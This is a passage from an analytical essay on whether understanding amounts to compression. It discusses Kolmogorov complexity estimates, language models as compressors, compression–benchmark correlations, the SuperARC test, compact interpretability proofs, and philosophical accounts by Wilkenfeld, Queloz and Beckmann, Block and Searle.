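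Estimates of the information two strings share are less reliable, because they subtract one upper bound from another, so the result can be too low or too high. Let a be a million random bytes and b an exact copy. gzip finds repetitions only within the last 32 kilobytes, so it can't use a to shorten b, and the estimated mutual information is zero instead of eight million bits. LZMA2 has practically no such limit and would find the copy. If a and b are instead both the first million binary digits of pi, LZMA2 can't shorten the digits on their own, but it can replace the second copy with a reference to the first, so the estimate is about a million bits. The true figure can't be much more than K(b), which is about 1,030 bits.

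In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) object that compressors like gzip measure something closer to Shannon entropy than to Kolmogorov complexity. They prefer the method that their co-author Zenil applied to pictures of cellular automata. The method runs many small programs, so it can detect a rule in a short string that contains no repetitions. But for longer strings it adds up the results for separate blocks, so it would also miss the rule behind a million digits of pi.

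### What people find hard to learn

For very small targets, researchers can choose a simple language and search it for the shortest description instead of using a compressor. Jacob Feldman did this in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning* (2000). Suppose objects are black or white, round or square, and large or small. The description "black" contains one feature, and "black and round, or white and square" contains four. A third concept covers objects that have an odd number of the features black, round and large. Its shortest formula using only "and", "or" and "not" contains ten features, counting repeats.

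Feldman tested 41 types of concept, each with three or four features and two to four positive examples. His participants saw which objects belonged to the concept and which didn't, then sorted the objects one at a time. He found that the difficulty of a concept was directly proportional to the length of its shortest formula. Length wasn't the only influence, because participants found a concept harder when he swapped the examples and the non-examples, which leaves the length of the formula unchanged.

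Even in this small language, the shortest formula can be hard to find, and Ronaldo Vigo pointed out in 2006 that some of Feldman's formulas could be shortened. The shortest formula's length also depends on the language. If we add "exclusive or", which means "one or the other but not both", the odd-number concept needs only three mentions instead of ten. People find this concept very hard, so "exclusive or" is probably not a basic operation in whatever language they use. We can therefore use experiments like Feldman's to learn about people's reference machine as well as about the concepts.

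Samuel Planton, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues applied the same idea to memory in *A Theory of Memory for Binary Sequences* (2021). Their language describes nested repetitions and alternations, so AABBAABBAABBAABB becomes, roughly, "two As then two Bs, four times". In five experiments, adults heard or saw a fixed sequence of two kinds of item and tried to detect occasional changes to it. The length of the shortest description predicted both how well they detected the changes and how complex they judged the sequences to be. It fitted the results better than six earlier models. A simpler hypothesis, that people only learn how often one item follows another, also predicted some of the results, but it explained much less once the researchers controlled for description length.

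Researchers have also asked people to produce sequences without a pattern. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues cite a study of 3,429 people in which this ability peaked at age 25. The study used five tasks, such as inventing a series of coin tosses. It shows that estimates of complexity can detect differences between people, but someone who is good at avoiding patterns isn't necessarily good at understanding them.

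The best-known evidence on what expertise adds comes from chess. *Atomic Units of X* (Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades, 2026) summarises experiments by William Chase and Herbert Simon in which skilled players remembered positions from real games far better than beginners did. Most of the advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. Later estimates suggest that a master knows 50,000 or more groups of pieces, and in one recall task the largest group that masters used typically had about 17 pieces. Listing 17 pieces one by one takes about 160 bits, at 6 bits for each square and 3.6 for each kind of piece, while picking out one of 50,000 familiar groups takes about 16 bits. A real position therefore has a much shorter description given a master's knowledge than given a beginner's, and K(b|a) is meant to express this difference. A random position contains few familiar groups, so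 the master's knowledge hardly shortens its description.

### Turning a predictor into a compressor

A person can't easily report what they know as a program, but a language model gives an explicit probability for every possible next piece of text. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, uses these probabilities to compress text.

Delétang and colleagues illustrate arithmetic coding with the word AIXI and a model whose only letters are A, I and X. We divide the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to the model's probabilities for the first letter. A comes first and has a probability of 0.45, so it gets the interval from 0 to 0.45. Since the first letter is A, we keep that interval and divide it in proportion to the probabilities for the second letter. I gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36. After the fourth letter, the remaining interval is 0.322 to 0.341.

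Any number in that interval identifies the word. The binary fraction 0.0101010 is one such number. It takes seven bits, and adding more digits to it never gives a number outside the interval. To decode it, the receiver runs the same model, finds which letter's interval contains the number, and divides that interval again to find the next letter. Seven bits is much less than the 32 bits a computer normally uses for four letters, but most of the saving comes from choosing from only three letters. Without any predictions, four such letters would take 6.3 bits, which also rounds up to seven.

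The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual letters. Naming an interval of width w takes about −log w bits, so the length of the code is approximately

Σ −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

A letter that the model gave a probability of one half takes one bit to encode, and a letter with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that compression therefore depends almost entirely on the quality of the predictions. Developers train a language model by minimising this same number of bits, averaged over the training text.

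A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. If adding a letter to a text makes the compressed version k bits longer, we can give that letter a weight of 2^(−k) and use the weights to predict the next letter. When Delétang and colleagues used gzip this way to continue an article about the House of Lords, it produced gibberish. Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind, continued the article in grammatical and mostly plausible sentences.

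### How much of a text does a language model supply?

The 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla compresses the Wikipedia file to 8.3 per cent of its size. But the receiver needs the model to decode the result, and at two bytes per parameter the model takes up 140 gigabytes. Counting the model as part of the description brings the total to 14,008.3 per cent of the original size. Chinchilla would have to compress about 950 gigabytes of similar text before its total, including the model, was smaller than LZMA2's.

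The two percentages estimate different things. If a is the model and b the text, the 8.3 per cent is an upper bound on K(b|a), about 660 million bits. The total that includes the model is an upper bound on K(b), but a very poor one. LZMA2 gives an estimate of 1,840 million bits for K(b), which makes Chinchilla's shared fraction 64 per cent. Delétang and colleagues also trained a small network with 3.2 million parameters on the first tenth of the file. It compresses the whole file to 17.7 per cent of its original size, including the network's own size. Changing only the estimate of K(b) to this figure lowers Chinchilla's shared fraction to 53 per cent.

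Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so part of its score may come from memorised passages. Its results on other kinds of data are harder to explain that way. Although its developers trained it on text, it reduced fragments of photographs to 48.0 per cent of their original size, compared with 58.5 for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 21.0 per cent, compared with 30.3 for the audio format FLAC. (The abstract gives slightly lower figures for Chinchilla.) The small network more than doubled the size of both. Each piece of speech lasted only about a tenth of a second, too short to contain most words, so Chinchilla must have picked up regularities in the sound wave and can't have understood what anyone was saying.

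### Do better compressors do better on tests?

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared 31 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. They measured compression by the number of bits a model needs per character of text. The texts were recent web pages, code and mathematical papers, chosen to reduce the chance that a model had seen them in training. Averaged over all areas, test scores fell almost in a straight line as the number of bits rose, with a correlation of −0.93. A model's score typically differed from the line by about three percentage points.

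The correlation was much weaker when the text didn't match the subject of the test, as when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the compression of ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code. They left the Qwen models out of the mathematics calculation because these seemed to have been trained on test questions and scored above the line. They also included only models that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, because that training makes a model worse at compressing arbitrary text. The result therefore doesn't directly apply to the chatbots most people use.

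*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) repeated the comparison between compression and programming ability with more languages and tasks, and found that a logarithmic curve fitted better than a straight line. On this account, the earlier tests found a straight line because they covered only part of the curve.

Whatever its shape, the relationship between compression and test scores is weak evidence about understanding unless the tests measure understanding. A model that has memorised many facts will compress web pages well and answer factual questions, so memory alone could produce some of the correlation. Larger models with more training data also tend to do better on both measures, which would make compression and test scores rise together even if neither caused the other.

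Bits per character is also a crude measure, because most of the bits have little to do with what we usually call understanding a text. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argues that predicting the end of a detective story requires a grasp of the plot. At Chinchilla's rate, a novel of 400,000 characters takes about 265,000 bits. If there are eight equally likely suspects, knowing who the murderer is saves three bits when the detective reveals the name, or about a thousandth of one per cent of the total. A model could easily save more than that by predicting commas better. A better test of whether it had followed the plot would measure only those three bits.

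### Sorting words into categories

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with more than 40 language models on a different kind of compression, sorting things into categories. The human data came from three psychological studies from the 1970s, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, and include people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, so the researchers grouped words with similar lists and checked whether the groups matched the human categories.

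They matched fairly well. On a scale where zero means no better than chance and one means identical, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT, a small model from 2018, reached 0.60 and did as well as models a hundred times its size. But the models mostly failed to reflect how typical an item is of its category. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, so the list for "bird" should be more similar to the list for "robin" than to the one for "penguin". For most models that generate text, the correlation between these similarities and people's ratings was below 0.2. Word2Vec, a much simpler method from 2013, scored between 0.35 and 0.44.

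Shani and colleagues then scored each way of grouping the words by

L = I(X;C) + β · D,

where a low score is good. I(X;C) is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is, and D is the average squared distance between an item's list and the average list for its group. Eight words in two groups of four have an I(X;C) of one bit. If each word has its own group, I(X;C) rises to three bits and D falls to zero. The groups derived from the models always scored better than the human categories, and the paper concludes that models compress aggressively while people keep more of the meaning.

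That conclusion is stronger than the method allows. The researchers formed the models' groups with an algorithm that looks for a low D. They then judged the human categories by the same distances, computed from the models' lists of numbers. People never saw those lists, so their categories were almost bound to score worse. The sum also adds bits to squared distances, though the two have no common unit, and a different β would change how much each counts.

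The paper also reports that L didn't predict scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was −0.20 across 13 models, which is too few to rule out a fairly strong negative correlation or a moderate positive one. The result also doesn't contradict the strong correlation that Huang and colleagues found, because grouping nouns compactly is different from predicting text well.

### SuperARC

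The *SuperARC* test asks for programs instead of predictions. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues gave language models 100 short binary sequences and asked for a formula that reproduces each one. They sorted the correct answers into three types. A "print" answer simply repeats the sequence, an "ordinal" answer lists the positions of the ones, and all other correct answers count as real models of the sequence. The score is

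φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100,

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of real models, ordinal answers and print answers. Each δ measures how much simpler the formulas are than the sequences. It is 0.76 for a formula as complex as its sequence and approaches one as the formula gets simpler.

The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.042 out of 1. All its answers were correct but ordinal, with a δ of 0.419. Claude 3.5 found real models for 6 per cent of the sequences and got 80 per cent wrong, for a score of 0.033. Several models printed every sequence and scored about 0.008. Many newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, got every sequence wrong and scored zero. The paper's own method, based on running many small programs, scored 1.000 "by design".

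The paper interprets these results as a lack of abstraction, and says newer models are worse at abstraction than older ones. There are reasons to doubt this. Copying out a short binary sequence is easy, and older models did it, so a newer model that gets all 100 wrong may have failed because of the form of its answers or the way the test elicited them. Models also did much better when the test included sequences of ordinary whole numbers. The paper attributes this to memory, which is plausible for famous sequences, but the models could equally have found rules that are easier to see in whole numbers.

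A deeper problem is that the scoring gives almost no credit to a model that prints a short sequence without a pattern, even though the shortest program for such a sequence on most machines, and so its best description, is the one that prints it. Hernández-Orallo's C-test avoids this by using only series that have a rule. *SuperARC* also measures simplicity with the same method that receives the perfect score. A different choice of small programs could change both the ideal answers and the ranking.

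### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have come closest to measuring how well one party comprehends another. In their work, B is a trained network and A is somebody who claims to know how it works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues test such a claim by using it to prove that the network is right at least a certain percentage of the time.

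The networks' task was to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, running a network on all 16,777,216 possible inputs proves exactly how accurate it is, but requires no insight into how it works. Someone who has found that the network pays most attention to the largest number and then copies it to the output can check separately that a larger number always draws more attention than a smaller one, and that the copying works. The amount of attention also depends on the last number in the list, so the first check involves combinations of three numbers, of which there are only 262,144.

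Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained networks. They measured a proof's length by the computation needed to check it, and its tightness by how close the accuracy it guaranteed came to the network's actual accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed both to require and to provide more understanding of the network's mechanism. They also tended to give weaker guarantees, but less so when the explanation behind them was more faithful to what the network does.

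The first finding follows partly from how the researchers measured understanding. They counted how many of the network's degrees of freedom a proof leaves unexplained, and a proof that leaves fewer unexplained has fewer cases to check. The second finding is more informative, because a proof based on a false explanation could have been just as short but would have guaranteed little or nothing.

Unlike K(b|a), this measure accounts for computing time. A complete copy of the network is not enough for a good score, because someone who has only the copy must still try every input. But a long proof doesn't show that A lacks understanding, since A may know of a mechanism without yet having found a way to use it in a proof. A short proof may also come from a computer search, in which case perhaps nobody understands it.

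Later work used the method to compare rival explanations. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier groups had explained such networks in different ways, but neither explanation led to a useful guarantee. Wu and colleagues' explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than trying every input and, for 45 per cent of the networks, guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), Chun Hei Yip and colleagues extended the approach to a kind of layer that the first study had left out.

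All these networks are tiny, but accidental details still make proofs about them difficult. A trained network contains many small irregularities that serve no purpose and follow no pattern. They usually cancel out, so an explanation can ignore them. A proof can't rest on that assumption. It has to include a check of each irregularity, which makes it long, or allow for the worst case, in which they all shift the answer in the wrong direction. Someone can therefore understand a network's mechanism correctly and still be unable to write a short proof that establishes much about its accuracy.

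## Does understanding consist in compression, or only produce it?

Counting bits alone gives credit to things that understand nothing, such as the archive and the memory stick. One remedy is to keep the link with compression but say more about who holds the short description and what they can do with it. Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression* (2019), does this with a definition that compares two people:

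In a given context, one person understands an object better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a more compact and accurate representation.

The object can be anything, including a proof, a painting or another person. Wilkenfeld measures the representation by the length of a two-part description, with a general hypothesis as the model. He calls understanding a representation/process pair, because the person needs a way to unpack what she has stored. She must also have some idea of which information matters. For example, someone who can recite the fonts in a logic textbook has information about logic, but not the kind an examiner wants.

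Chaitin's thesis depends only on whether a program is much shorter than its output. Wilkenfeld also requires a process, which excludes somebody who holds an encrypted text without the key. His definition depends on context, which explains why the same knowledge may count as understanding logic when a student takes an exam but not when a university hires a professor. He includes accuracy provisionally, since some philosophers think people can understand a subject through a false theory. He defines understanding only for human minds. This stipulation excludes the archive and the electrons, but it means we can't use his definition to decide whether a machine understands anything.

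### The memorised proof and the late father

A soundness proof shows that a system of logic never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. One of Wilkenfeld's fellow students memorised an entire soundness proof so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten one step, even a trivial one, he would have been lost. A logician remembers the strategy and the rules and works out the rest, so she can derive more of the proof from less memorised information. Wilkenfeld grants that she would also be stuck if she forgot the rules or how to do a proof by induction.

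It is unclear whether the logician's skill at filling in steps counts towards the length of her description. Suppose the proof is 20,000 bits long and the student remembers all of it. The logician remembers only 2,000 bits about this proof, but relies on a million bits of general mathematical knowledge. If we leave that knowledge out, anybody could score well by hiding the whole proof in the part we don't count, as with the rock and its decoder. If we include it, the student has the shorter description. The logician's is shorter only when the comparison covers many proofs. For 100 proofs of this length, the student needs 2,000,000 bits and the logician needs 1,200,000. Wilkenfeld's measure therefore works better for a subject than for a single proof.

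Another objection is that people can understand an event without compressing anything. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter understands that he came home late because a meeting ran long, though she has no broader theory of meetings. He replies that his definition only ranks people by how well they understand something. His daughter may have some understanding, but his spouse has more because the spouse has sat through such meetings and can infer what might have prolonged this one and how he felt about it.

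The ranking is right, but the definition doesn't quite imply it. The definition clearly favours someone who generates more information from an equally long description, or the same information from a shorter one. The spouse generates more information, but from more stored knowledge. Wilkenfeld suggests comparing the ratio of output to stored information. But suppose the daughter can generate 1,000 bits from 100, while the spouse can generate 90,000 from 10,000. The ratios are 10 and 9, so the daughter ranks higher. Counting the bits saved gives 900 and 80,000, which puts the spouse ahead. The definition needs a rule like this, and Wilkenfeld doesn't supply one.

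Some explanations also seem to make matters more complicated. Physicists, for example, explain the familiar idea of heat by the random motion of vast numbers of molecules. Wilkenfeld answers that the representation a person uses to understand heat has to fit in her head, so it must be simpler than the molecules. That is true, but a blurred photograph of a crowd is also simpler than the crowd. The argument shows that human understanding is limited in size, but it doesn't show that a smaller representation gives more understanding.

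### The overfitted curve

Wilkenfeld thinks the main benefit of compression is that it stops people from mistaking noise for a pattern. In his example, 22 data points are scattered around a parabola. A polynomial of degree ten can fit the points more closely than a parabola can, but it also fits some of the noise, so it predicts new points badly.

One person might remember the degree-ten curve, and another the parabola and the exact error at each point. The second person seems to understand the data better, but Wilkenfeld believes that his definition favours the first. He accepts this unwelcome result for anyone who wants to understand only these 22 points. For understanding their place in the wider world, he prefers the parabola, because it predicts future data more accurately.

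He probably concedes too much. A polynomial of degree ten has eleven coefficients and a parabola has three. If each takes 20 bits, the extra eight add 160 bits. When the deviations are random, the more flexible curve typically reduces the errors by about a quarter, which saves less than half a bit per point, or about 9 bits in all. A full two-part description must include the remaining errors for both curves, and the parabola's is shorter even for these 22 points. The degree-ten curve's description could be shorter if the curve passed exactly through all of them, but eleven coefficients can generally make a curve pass through only eleven points, and hitting the other eleven would be an extraordinary coincidence.

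### Calculators and being told

Wilkenfeld argues that people who need a calculator can still understand their subject, even if understanding means being able to generate information. A scientist whose computer has just frozen still understands a great deal, because she knows roughly what result to expect and how to set up the calculation, and she may remember earlier results. Somebody who knows only which button starts the program, or only whom to ask, doesn't understand much.

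Philosophers disagree about whether one person can give another understanding just by telling them something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Linda Zagzebski holds that each person has to do the grasping for herself, and Alison Hills compares understanding to a skill, which a teacher can't pass on in a sentence. But Stephen Grimm thinks that if you arrive late and say "traffic", a listener with the right background understands why you were late.

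Conditional complexity supports Grimm on this point. The word "traffic" takes only a few dozen bits, and the listener's knowledge of roads supplies the rest. Someone who had never seen a road would learn almost nothing from it. But the listener had most of the understanding before hearing the word, so the example doesn't show that a single word can convey an understanding of an unfamiliar subject.

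### One symbol instead of five

Wilkenfeld's account resembles unificationism, the view of Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher that we understand more when we can derive more phenomena from fewer assumptions or patterns of argument. In 1993, Paul Humphreys challenged that view with the example of the Sheffer stroke, a logical symbol that means "not both". This symbol alone can define "and", "or", "not" and the other usual connectives, and in 1917 Jean Nicod derived all of propositional logic from a single axiom written with it. Nicod's system is more unified than ordinary logic, but most people find it much harder to understand.

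Wilkenfeld replies that most people can only memorise such a system by rote, so it compresses nothing for them. The proof his fellow student memorised was about a system of this kind.

Queloz and Beckmann explain the difficulty with the two-part description. Using a single symbol shortens the model, but it lengthens everything people say with it. "A or B" becomes

(A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B),

where ↑ is the Sheffer stroke, and "A if and only if B" takes twelve letters and eleven strokes. They conclude that the system is a false economy for ordinary reasoning, although it teaches something to a person who is studying logic itself.

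However, length accounts for only a little of the difficulty. Anyone who starts from the stroke can define the usual connectives in a few lines and then write as everyone else does. The definitions add a fixed length of perhaps a hundred bits, like the constant in the invariance theorem, so the two systems are almost equally good by description length. They differ in what people can do easily without the definitions, which is why Wilkenfeld needs to mention human minds.

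### Kepler and the stenographer

Queloz and Beckmann deny that understanding is the same as compression. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could also shorten Brahe's catalogue by rewriting it in shorthand, but this would not help anyone understand the heavens better.

The stenographer is a serious problem for Wilkenfeld's definition. She can regenerate the same information as Brahe from a shorter description, so by that definition she understands the planets better than he does. Wilkenfeld considers a similar trick, in which somebody remembers a rule for a run of similar symbols in a proof and memorises the rest. He answers that his definition concerns what people can actually use and that they would hardly ever find such tricks useful, but stenographers use shorthand every day.

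Shorthand can also save a lot of space. Suppose an astronomer types each of the 73,000 angles in the table for the position of Mars as six digits, which a computer stores at eight bits per digit. The table then takes 3,504,000 bits. Six digits can represent a million values, and 20 bits are enough to distinguish them, so a better notation cuts the table to 1,460,000 bits. That saves 58 per cent without any knowledge of Mars. Saving much more requires exploiting patterns in the planet's motion, and a program based on the law of gravitation takes only 8,000 bits.

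On Queloz and Beckmann's account, a system understands a domain if it has a mental model that captures how the domain's parts are related and makes data about the domain easier to predict and compress. A mechanic has such a model of an engine if she knows that the coolant carries away heat and that a faulty thermostat can block its flow. She can use the model to predict what will happen, so she doesn't need to store those predictions separately. Compression therefore follows from understanding, and Queloz and Beckmann call it the "representational shadow" of the model. Understanding is deeper if the model is shorter, more accurate or wider in scope. Newton's laws give a deeper understanding than Kepler's because they also cover comets, tides and falling objects.

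A program that makes zip files seems to be a counterexample, since it compresses a text without understanding it. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the program captures some structure, namely repeated strings and the frequencies of symbols, but not the structure of what the text is about. The stenographer likewise exploits regularities in Brahe's notation, while Kepler found regularities in the motion of the planets. They think we should ask whether a language model has captured patterns in the words or in the world the words describe.

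This reply explains why the amount of compression is a poor guide to understanding. But it makes the account depend on what we count as the data, which Queloz and Beckmann's formula doesn't specify. If the data are the typed catalogue, shorthand shortens future catalogues as well as past ones, so it passes a test based on new data. Shorthand stops helping only if we describe the data as positions in an efficient code.

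Queloz and Beckmann's disagreement with Wilkenfeld is also narrower than it first appears. Their definition still requires a model that makes compression possible, and Wilkenfeld's representation with its process is very close to such a model. Wilkenfeld thinks the model counts as understanding because it generates a lot from a little, while Queloz and Beckmann think it counts because its structure matches that of its target. The stenographer example is good evidence that Queloz and Beckmann are right.

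### Why human theories are short

Queloz and Beckmann also ask why people prize theories that fit on a page. They suppose that a mental model M should minimise

L(future data | M) + λ · L(M),

where L is length in bits and λ says how much weight to give to simplicity. Suppose one model takes 1,000 bits and leaves 50,000 bits of future data unexplained, while another takes 30,000 bits and leaves 10,000. With λ = 1, the totals are 51,000 and 40,000, so the longer model is better. With λ = 2, they are 52,000 and 70,000, and the shorter one is better. Since nobody has the future data yet, people have to use past data as a substitute, which is one reason to penalise long models that might have fitted the noise.

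Limited memory gives people another reason to keep their models short. Queloz and Beckmann think this explains why human theories aren't enormous, but not why they are so compact, so they propose a social explanation. We constantly rely on people such as pilots and doctors, and can rarely watch them long enough to learn how they would handle an unfamiliar case. Asking for an explanation is quicker. Experts therefore benefit from principles they can state in a few words, and teachers need principles they can pass on to students.

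A machine trained only to predict accurately doesn't have to explain itself to gain people's trust, or teach anyone. Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop what they call opaque understanding, in which a huge model predicts well but nobody can follow it. Their examples are neural networks and large climate models. Historians often have the opposite, a simple scheme that makes sense of events but predicts little.

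Some human understanding is also hard to put into words, like a chess grandmaster's feel for a position. Queloz and Beckmann answer that a model can be tacit. The grandmaster hasn't stored every position, so her success with new ones suggests that she has compressed her experience, even if she can't state the rules. They claim only that social life pushes people towards explicit principles, not that all understanding becomes explicit.

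The social explanation is plausible, but Queloz and Beckmann don't test it. Short theories are easier to remember, less likely to fit noise and easier to teach, so people's preference for them doesn't show which of these advantages matters most. A useful test would be whether experts who never have to teach or justify themselves hold more complicated theories than those who do.

Here, a model's length must also mean the length of a description people can work with, rather than its Kolmogorov complexity. Kolmogorov complexity can be low even for a huge network like AlphaZero's, but such a network is still opaque because people can't use its short description to follow what it does.

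### Would it help to compress a lookup table?

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell whether a hidden conversation partner is a person. The machine's programmers have listed every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. Block argued that the machine, now often called Blockhead, is no more intelligent than a toaster, because the programmers worked out every reply in advance.

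Nobody could build Block's machine. If the judge types 5,000 characters, and each carries about one bit of information, there are about 2^5,000, or 10^1,505, different things the judge might type. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. But to show that the right behaviour isn't enough for intelligence, Block only needed the machine to be possible in principle.

Modest compression would make no difference to Block's argument. If a file format removed 99 per cent of the table, about 10^1,503 entries would be left, and the machine would still be looking up its replies. To reproduce the table's behaviour on a real computer with 10^15 bits of storage, for example, a program would have to use patterns that run through immense numbers of conversations, such as grammar, the meanings of words and the things people usually want. The programmers couldn't have chosen each reply in advance,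 so Block's reason for calling the machine stupid would no longer apply. That wouldn't prove that the program understood anything, since a calculator that tests for primes doesn't look up its answers either.

Blockhead and the compressed machine have roughly the same Kolmogorov complexity, since the short program can generate the whole table, but they arrive at a reply in different ways. The short program might work by simulating the programmers as they write the table. If a simulated programmer can understand a conversation, then something in that machine would understand it, but not because the program is short.

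John Searle's Chinese Room argument, from 1980, challenges the idea that running a program of any length is enough for understanding. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to the symbols that come in. Chinese speakers outside find his answers sensible, but he has no idea what they mean. Wilkenfeld says that the student who memorised the soundness proof was, to some extent, in the same position.

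In the late 1990s, partly in response to Searle, David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed that the Turing test should also require the machine to have a compressed representation of the subject it is talking about. They linked compression to inductive learning, the ability to find general patterns in examples, and considered such learning necessary for intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient.

Their requirement excludes Blockhead, but in an hour-long test it may exclude little else, because any machine that somebody could build is vastly smaller than Blockhead's lookup table. The requirement is more useful for short tests, in which a stock of prepared answers might fool the judge.

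The view that understanding consists in compression doesn't answer Searle's Chinese room argument. The rulebook could be the shortest program that does the job, and the man following it still wouldn't know Chinese. Many critics reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, book and room. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do everything in his head, and he would still understand nothing. A shorter book only makes this easier to imagine. Searle and his critics disagree about whether running a program can ever amount to understanding, and the program's length has no bearing on that.

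### Knowing what depends on what

Many philosophers hold that understanding something requires grasping its causes, or more generally what depends on what. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grimm holds that a person who understands a system has a "mobile" mental map of it and can anticipate how changing one part would change the others. Henk de Regt emphasises the ability to apply a theory, for example by recognising its characteristic consequences. Kareem Khalifa thinks understanding something is just knowing a correct explanation of it, with no special ability involved.

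Grimm's view gives a good result for the lamp box. The clerk with the list can say what would happen if somebody flipped a switch, but not if somebody cut a wire. An engineer with the wiring diagram can work out both.

However, the clerk could answer every question about single cuts with a longer list. If the box has 500 wires, a table of the lamp's responses after each possible single cut has 500 × 65,536 entries, or about 33 million. Any test based only on prediction is open to Block's objection, because a long enough list will pass it. Compression helps here because a list covering every combination of cuts would need more than 2^500 entries, so somebody who could answer questions about any combination would need a rule. This requirement excludes long lists, and the need to track dependencies in the target excludes the stenographer.

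Wilkenfeld objects that causes can't be essential to understanding, since people understand mathematics, where nothing causes anything. This works against accounts that mention only causes, but not against Grimm's, because his dependencies can include logical ones. Wilkenfeld also argues that we sometimes understand an event by its effects. In some contexts, understanding the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand mainly means knowing that it helped to start the First World War. Wilkenfeld had forgotten who the archduke was, but inferred from the assassination's role in starting the war that the archduke must have been important and his killers foreign. The example shows that an effect can be worth remembering, but it is less convincing as a case of understanding why the assassination happened.

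Hills raises a different objection to the view that understanding is a kind of knowledge. A student learns from a good book why Napoleon was a great general, but her usually reliable history teacher then tells her that he wasn't. Hills argues that if the student ignores the teacher, she still understands why Napoleon was great but no longer knows why, because she has dismissed good evidence that he wasn't. Wilkenfeld agrees, since his definition doesn't depend on how a person came by her representation or whether she is justified in trusting it. He accepts that somebody can acquire understanding by sheer luck.

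### Compressible graphs

Compression and dependencies are easy to combine. Morales Carbonell (2023), in *Compressing Graphs*, represents a person's understanding as a graph, a set of points joined by links. The points might stand for events, facts or the parts of a machine, and the links for causes or logical relations. A second graph represents the target, and the person's understanding is accurate to the extent that the two graphs match. To understand the target, she must also be able to use and alter her graph. Morales Carbonell leaves it to psychologists to find out whether people store information in this form.

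We can compress a graph by writing a summary and a list of corrections. Suppose 100 towns have direct roads between all but ten of the 4,950 possible pairs. We can say that every pair has a road and list the ten exceptions, instead of listing all 4,940 roads. This is another two-part description, with the summary as the model.

Morales Carbonell doesn't think more compression is always better. A summary may leave out a detail that some task requires, and a very compact graph may be slow to use. He also suggests measuring how well connected a graph is, for example by counting how many links must be removed before it splits into separate pieces. A well-connected graph is more likely to stay connected when its owner forgets something or revises a belief.

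Connectedness can conflict with compression. In the memorised soundness proof, forgetting one step cuts off every step after it. Extra connections between steps would make the proof easier to recover, but if they follow from the existing ones they are redundant, and compression removes redundancy. Wilkenfeld points out that people can keep information in both compressed and uncompressed form. He has memorised the multiplication table up to twelve, for example, and also knows how to work it out by repeated addition. His definition allows this, but does not count the protection that the second copy provides as part of understanding.

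### Can two equally short descriptions differ?

Morales Carbonell discusses an example from Georgi Gardiner in which two robots have the same facts about a topic. One stores them as a list, while the other also stores links between the facts, and Gardiner argues that the second robot is in the better position. The links take up space, though, so the robots' descriptions aren't equally long.

A street map allows a fairer comparison. Suppose a town has 32 junctions and 102 one-way streets. We can record the streets in a grid with one bit for every ordered pair of junctions, which takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 bits. Or we can list them, using five bits for the junction at each end, which takes 1,020 bits. The lengths are almost equal and the information is identical. Checking whether a street leads from junction 7 to junction 19 takes one look at the grid, but up to 102 entries of an unsorted list,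 so someone with little time can do more with the grid on this task. With enough time, both maps give the same answers, so it seems better to call this a difference in convenience than in understanding.

A more important difference arises when the descriptions conflict about what depends on what. Suppose somebody observes a switch and a lamp 10,000 times and finds that, each time, either both are on or both are off. "The lamp does whatever the switch does" and "the switch does whatever the lamp does" are equally long. Each rule reproduces all the observations when combined with a record of either the switch or the lamp. But if somebody unscrews the bulb while the switch is on, the second rule wrongly implies that the switch will turn off. A person who relies on that rule understands the lamp less well, although her description is just as short.

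Morales Carbonell mentions a hypothesis that compression works better if we describe causes first and then effects given their causes. This hypothesis can't distinguish these two rules, because the switch and the lamp determine each other exactly in the record. Wilkenfeld could reject the second rule as inaccurate, or say that information about unscrewing the bulb is useful in this context. Either reply gives the right answer without relying on the length of the description.
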